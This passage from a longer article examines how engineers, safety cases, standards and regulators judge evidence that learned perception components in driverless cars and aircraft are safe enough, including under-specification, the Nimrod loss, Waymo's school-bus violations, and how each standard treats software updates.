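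Suppose a later method removed the false alarms and still missed only 4.3% of unfamiliar situations. If one dangerous situation in 1,000 involves a person lying in the road, and the detector never recognises such people, the check would reduce the overall miss rate from 100 in 100,000 to about 4 in 100,000, which is still four times the target. The calculation also holds only if a fallen pedestrian is as easy to flag as a photograph from a different collection. There is no formula for "unfamiliar", just as there is none for "pedestrian", and a picture of ordinary clothes on ordinary asphalt may not differ much from the training data.

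## How safety cases and regulators judge the evidence

A proof about braking distances, a test score for the detector and a fleet's crash record support different claims, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify putting the car on the road. A safety case sets out the reasons for that decision so that others can check them. Its writers start with the main claim, divide it into narrower ones and attach evidence to the narrowest. At each step they explain why the broader claim would be true if the narrower ones were.

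Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the case might fail. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, distinguish defeaters by whether they challenge the claim, the evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. A video of the car hitting someone would rebut the claim that it always stops, while mislabelled test images would undermine the evidence. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence gives no reason to believe the claim, even if the evidence is sound and the claim is true.

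### A safety case for the braking system

The main claim in the braking example is that the system fails in at most one in 100,000 dangerous situations within its operational design domain. A much shortened case might look like this:

| Narrower claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers the dangerous situations in the domain. | Crash records and expert review | Nobody on the team thought of people lying in the road. |
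| The detector misses at most seven people in a million. | 430,000 test situations without a miss | Everyone in the tests was upright. |
| The car stops in time for anyone the detector reports. | A proof of the braking rule, and brake tests on wet roads | Some roads are more slippery than the proof assumes. |
| The cars run the software that the engineers tested. | Version records | The engineers have since retrained the detector. |
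| The company would notice misses in service. | Fleet monitoring | The logs record collisions but not near misses. |

Under-specification enters in the second row, at the step from the test results to the claim about people in general. Recall that Rule 2 brakes for anyone in the car's path and Rule 8 only for people who are upright. Bayes' theorem gives the odds between them after the tests:

$$\frac{P(\text{Rule 2} \mid \text{results})}{P(\text{Rule 8} \mid \text{results})} = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{Rule 2})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{Rule 8})} \times \frac{P(\text{Rule 2})}{P(\text{Rule 8})}$$

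If everyone in the tests was upright, both rules predict the same results and the middle fraction is 1, so the odds after 430,000 tests are the same as before. This is an undercutting defeater, because the results are all genuine but don't favour either rule.

Engineers can deal with an overlooked hazard once somebody has identified it. They can add fallen people to the tests, or fit a second sensor that makes the car brake for any large solid object. But hazards have to be identified in the hazard analysis in the first row, where the evidence is mostly expert judgement. More testing in the second row cannot make up for a hazard that the analysis missed.

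Doubt also accumulates in long arguments. If a case needs ten narrow claims to be true and reviewers are 95% sure of each, their confidence in the whole case could be as low as 50%, or would be about 60% if the doubts are independent. Several researchers have proposed more elaborate ways to calculate confidence in a safety case. Graydon and Holloway, at NASA, reviewed these proposals in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results, so the overall verdict still usually depends on judgement.

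### Faults that safety cases caught and missed

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case. In the official review of 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for 30 years.

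Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases make this kind of mistake more likely. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and to interpret doubtful results in its favour, which is known as confirmation bias. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe. Writing down defeaters is partly a response to this criticism. It helps most when the person looking for them gains nothing from the product's release, since a developer can easily list many defeaters that are simple to answer.

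Reviews sometimes catch unsupported claims, as they did with the original reliability target for Sizewell B's protection software. In 2006, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues found faulty reasoning in published safety cases, which was possible only because the arguments were in writing. However, the writers and earlier reviewers had left those errors in.

There is little evidence on how often safety cases prevent accidents. For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners about the claimed benefits, but had to rely largely on experience and opinion. A controlled comparison would need similar systems developed with and without safety cases, and enough accidents to compare, which is impractical for reactors or airliners.

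### Two reports from the National Academies

In 2007 a committee of the US National Academies examined what evidence people should require before depending on software. Its report, *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?*, concluded that testing is indispensable but rarely enough on its own to show that software is highly dependable. Tests cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so a developer who relies on them has to justify generalising from the tested cases to the claimed property. The committee wanted developers to make explicit claims, support them with a case combining tests and mathematical analysis, and keep designs simple enough to analyse.

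In their 2025 report on machine learning, the National Academies conclude that "verification is forced to rely on testing" because nobody can define in terms of pixels what it means for an image to contain a car, and because existing proofs about networks are too restrictive and too limited in scale. Solvers have since handled some much larger networks, but the lack of such a definition is still an obstacle.

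The two reports are compatible. If testing is rarely enough, and engineers rely mostly on testing to assess learned perception, then a demanding safety claim should not depend on a learned detector alone. The 2025 report says that current learned components "fall short of safety-critical standards" because their training favours common events over rare ones. It recommends setting a separate accuracy target for each type of scenario and collecting enough data to meet it. The rest of the car should also allow for errors, for example by slowing down and turning up its headlights when it cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead.

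Another of its recommendations addresses the gap in the first row of the safety case. Several teams would write the requirements independently, and close agreement would be a sign that the requirements were right. This would probably catch many omissions. But separate teams can make the same mistakes, as they did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, so teams that agree could all have forgotten people lying in the road.

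### Simple guards around learned components

Bloomfield and Rushby, two specialists in the assurance of critical systems, take the demand for simplicity furthest. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they start from the traditional principle that engineers should understand the behaviour of a critical component almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. They therefore propose trusting the learned parts as little as possible and surrounding them with simpler components, or "guards", that engineers can check thoroughly.

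This argument is strong where the guard can directly measure what it needs. The water heater's monitor reads the temperature itself, so it can detect boiling water whatever a learned component does. A car's guard has to detect whether someone is in the road, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that this will often require machine learning. They suggest ways to reduce this dependence, such as using different kinds of sensors and dividing the operational design domain into very small parts, each with its own limited perception task. These measures reduce the trust required, but engineers still need evidence that the remaining learned parts work.

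### Average safety and the cost of delay

Supporters of early deployment point to the people human drivers kill while driverless cars are held back. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report, Kalra and Groves modelled hundreds of possible futures for driverless cars. They compared introducing the cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all of these futures, and the difference sometimes exceeded half a million lives over several decades.

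The reasoning is sound if the cars really are 10% safer, but showing this is difficult. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 11 billion miles was for showing a 20% lower death rate. By the same method, showing a 10% lower rate would take more than 40 billion miles. No company could drive that far before deploying its cars widely, so in practice an early decision relies on injury rates, simulation and judgement about the design. Besides averages, Waymo's published approach to safety cases, from 2023, includes hazard analysis, scenario tests and monitoring.

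Koopman, who helped to write UL 4600, the main safety-case standard for driverless cars, doubts that a good average safety record is enough to show that the cars are safe. Waymo's cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman reasons that if this behaviour was new in the autumn of 2025, the earlier safe miles were driven by different software and failed to predict how the cars would behave around buses. If Waymo's recall report is right, this is what happened.

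Koopman also roughly estimates that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school-bus rules, which is hard to reconcile with Waymo's belief that its updated cars are better than people. The number of recorded violations also depends on how they are detected. Austin's school buses had cameras, whereas the reports from Atlanta depended on someone seeing a car break the rule.

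A company can withdraw its driverless cars from one situation where they do worse and keep most of their benefit. A reader of the article argued to Koopman that the cars may be worth accepting if they greatly reduce deaths overall but do worse in a few rare situations. That is a fair argument against banning the whole fleet, but a much weaker one for continuing to drive past schools. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon on school days. That is about 41 of the week's 168 hours, so Waymo could have agreed and still run its service for about three quarters of the week. California later took a similar approach by barring the cars from freeways and letting them continue elsewhere.

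Averages also don't show who bears the risk. Koopman and the legal scholar William Widen have argued that a lower overall death rate would not excuse negligent driving, or a shift of risk from passengers to pedestrians. A fleet could halve deaths among its passengers, kill more people who had fallen in the road, and still cause fewer deaths overall. Comparing total deaths cannot settle whether that would be acceptable, because that is an ethical question.

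### Standards for cars

In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against the federal rules, and no federal agency approves driving software before release. Voluntary standards therefore largely define what counts as good evidence. ISO 26262, the traditional standard, fits learned components badly. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) reports workshops in which Swedish car engineers confirmed that many of the standard's methods conflict with the nature of neural networks. For instance, reviewing source code line by line reveals little about a network whose behaviour depends on millions of fitted numbers.

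UL 4600, now in its third edition (2023), requires a safety case for the whole driverless vehicle. It lists hazards and pitfalls that the developer has to address or justify leaving out, which makes accidental omissions less likely. It doesn't set a minimum number of miles or tests. Independent assessors check the case, and the developer has to keep it up to date and define measurements that would show when one of its claims is failing in service.

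Under ISO 21448 (2022), which covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, engineers sort situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then try to make the known hazards acceptably rare and to discover the unknown ones. A person lying in the road, for example, is an unknown hazard until somebody thinks of it or a test car encounters it.

Statistics can give some idea of how much is still unknown. By an estimate named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next situation will be of a new type is about

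$$\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of situations observed}}$$

If engineers have recorded a million dangerous situations and 50 types have appeared only once, about one future situation in 20,000 will be of a type they have never seen. That rate is five times the whole system's target of one failure in 100,000, so the car could meet the target only by handling most of these situations correctly without having been tested on them. The estimate requires someone to recognise when a situation is of a new type. If the labels distinguish only "pedestrian" from "cyclist", a person lying down will count as a familiar type.

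ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies the ideas of both ISO standards to components that use AI. It sets out a safety process for the data, the training and the finished model, and requires an argument that the component meets its safety requirements. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO uses to publish guidance before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

### Learned and learning systems in aviation

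An aircraft maker, unlike an American car maker, needs a regulator's approval before its design can carry passengers. Regulators have traditionally relied on traceability, in which engineers derive the requirements for each part from those for the aircraft and then show which lines of code meet which requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) says that machine learning breaks these links, because nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights back to a requirement. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation regulator, also describes under-specification in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific authorities, which says that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully through requirements.

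The FAA separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Engineers can examine the version of a learned system that will fly, and the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for these systems, although the detailed methods need work. Because engineers cannot examine each version of a learning system in advance, they would have to assure the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may need new regulations, such as repeated certification.

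The distinction reflects a view the industry already held. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *AFE 87*, reported on a project whose members included Airbus, Boeing, the FAA and NASA. The members concluded that the first learned systems in commercial aircraft would finish learning during development. They also thought a Simplex-style monitor could keep such a system safe if it could detect and stop bad behaviour quickly enough.

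European regulators have gone further towards binding rules. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, partly to carry out the EU's AI Act. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA has yet to respond. Ryan also reports that a second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA says it currently does not permit learning during operation in certified settings. Developers have to retrain offline and introduce the new model through a controlled, documented change.

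EASA also limits what a learned component may do. Aviation engineers give each component an assurance level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. In its 2024 guidance, EASA says it will at first accept components trained on labelled examples only below levels A and B, and components trained without labels only at level D. It sets these limits because methods for meeting the strictest objectives do not exist yet. For now, EASA handles the question of how much evidence is enough by keeping learned components out of the roles that would need the most. Driverless cars have no such limit, and they already use learned detectors for tasks in which a failure can kill.

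ARP6983/ED-324, a joint standard from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, should eventually supply some of the missing methods for systems that finish learning before release. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) expected to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of the group writing it, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A supplementary report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), an American research report, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify learned systems with confidence.

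### What an update triggers

The documents differ most in how they treat a system that changes.

| Document | Status in late 2026 | Learning in operation | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition | Possible if the safety case shows that it stays safe | Developers revise the affected parts of the safety case. |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | No separate regime; the developer must show that the risk is acceptable | Developers look for new hazards and repeat the affected analysis and tests. |
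| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | Concentrates on models trained before release | Developers repeat the affected safety work on the new model. |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not a binding rule | Left to research | Each new version needs safety assurance. |
| EASA proposal | Awaiting EASA's response to comments | Not permitted in certified settings | The developer makes a controlled and documented change. |
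| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Outside its scope | The change goes through the usual approval of aircraft design changes. |

The FAA recognises that its approach limits how often a company can update its software, because each version needs fresh assurance. This reduces safety when the update would correct a dangerous fault. The FAA therefore wants assurance methods that scale with the size of the change, so that a small revision does not require repeating all the original work.

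Assuring every version might not have caught Waymo's school-bus fault. The engineers would have needed a test in which the car waits beside a bus and the new prediction software treats it as an obstruction. Requiring developers to repeat their tests after an update helps when the update breaks something the tests cover. To find other faults, developers need to ask what the change could affect and write new tests, which again depends on judgement.

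Prohibiting learning in operation has a clearer benefit. The system in service remains the one engineers examined, and a fault like the slow drift in gains that Rohrs and colleagues described cannot develop during a flight. But a fixed model can still follow Rule 8. It can also become less suitable as the world changes, so EASA also requires monitoring in service.

### Credit for past service and lives saved

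Regulators also disagree about whether a long record without failures should count. Daniels and Tudor (*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, 2022) point out that IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, accepts statistical evidence about software. For its strictest level, an annex gives 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence, the same number the 3/*r* rule gives. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, does not accept failure rates calculated this way.

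Daniels and Tudor side with the aviation standard. They imagine a program that fails on 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have completed 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020 and failed the next day. They conclude that a reliability claim holds only for the version tested, on the same hardware and in the same conditions of use.

Their example is a good warning about service records, but it doesn't show that statistics cannot apply to software, because four consecutive years are not a random sample of dates. If testers had drawn about 4,400 dates at random from the whole calendar, they would have had a 95% chance of including a 29 February. Testers can't do the same for a car, because nobody has a complete list of road situations to sample from.

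EASA may soon give some credit for safety benefits too. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an explainer on the draft guidance EASA released in June, describes a proposed allowance for systems that make operations safer overall. A developer who demonstrated such a benefit might qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual. The proposal partly reflects the argument that delay can do harm, since excessive demands for evidence can keep a useful system out of the cockpit. But a special EASA board would have to agree, and the allowance would never apply where a failure could be catastrophic.
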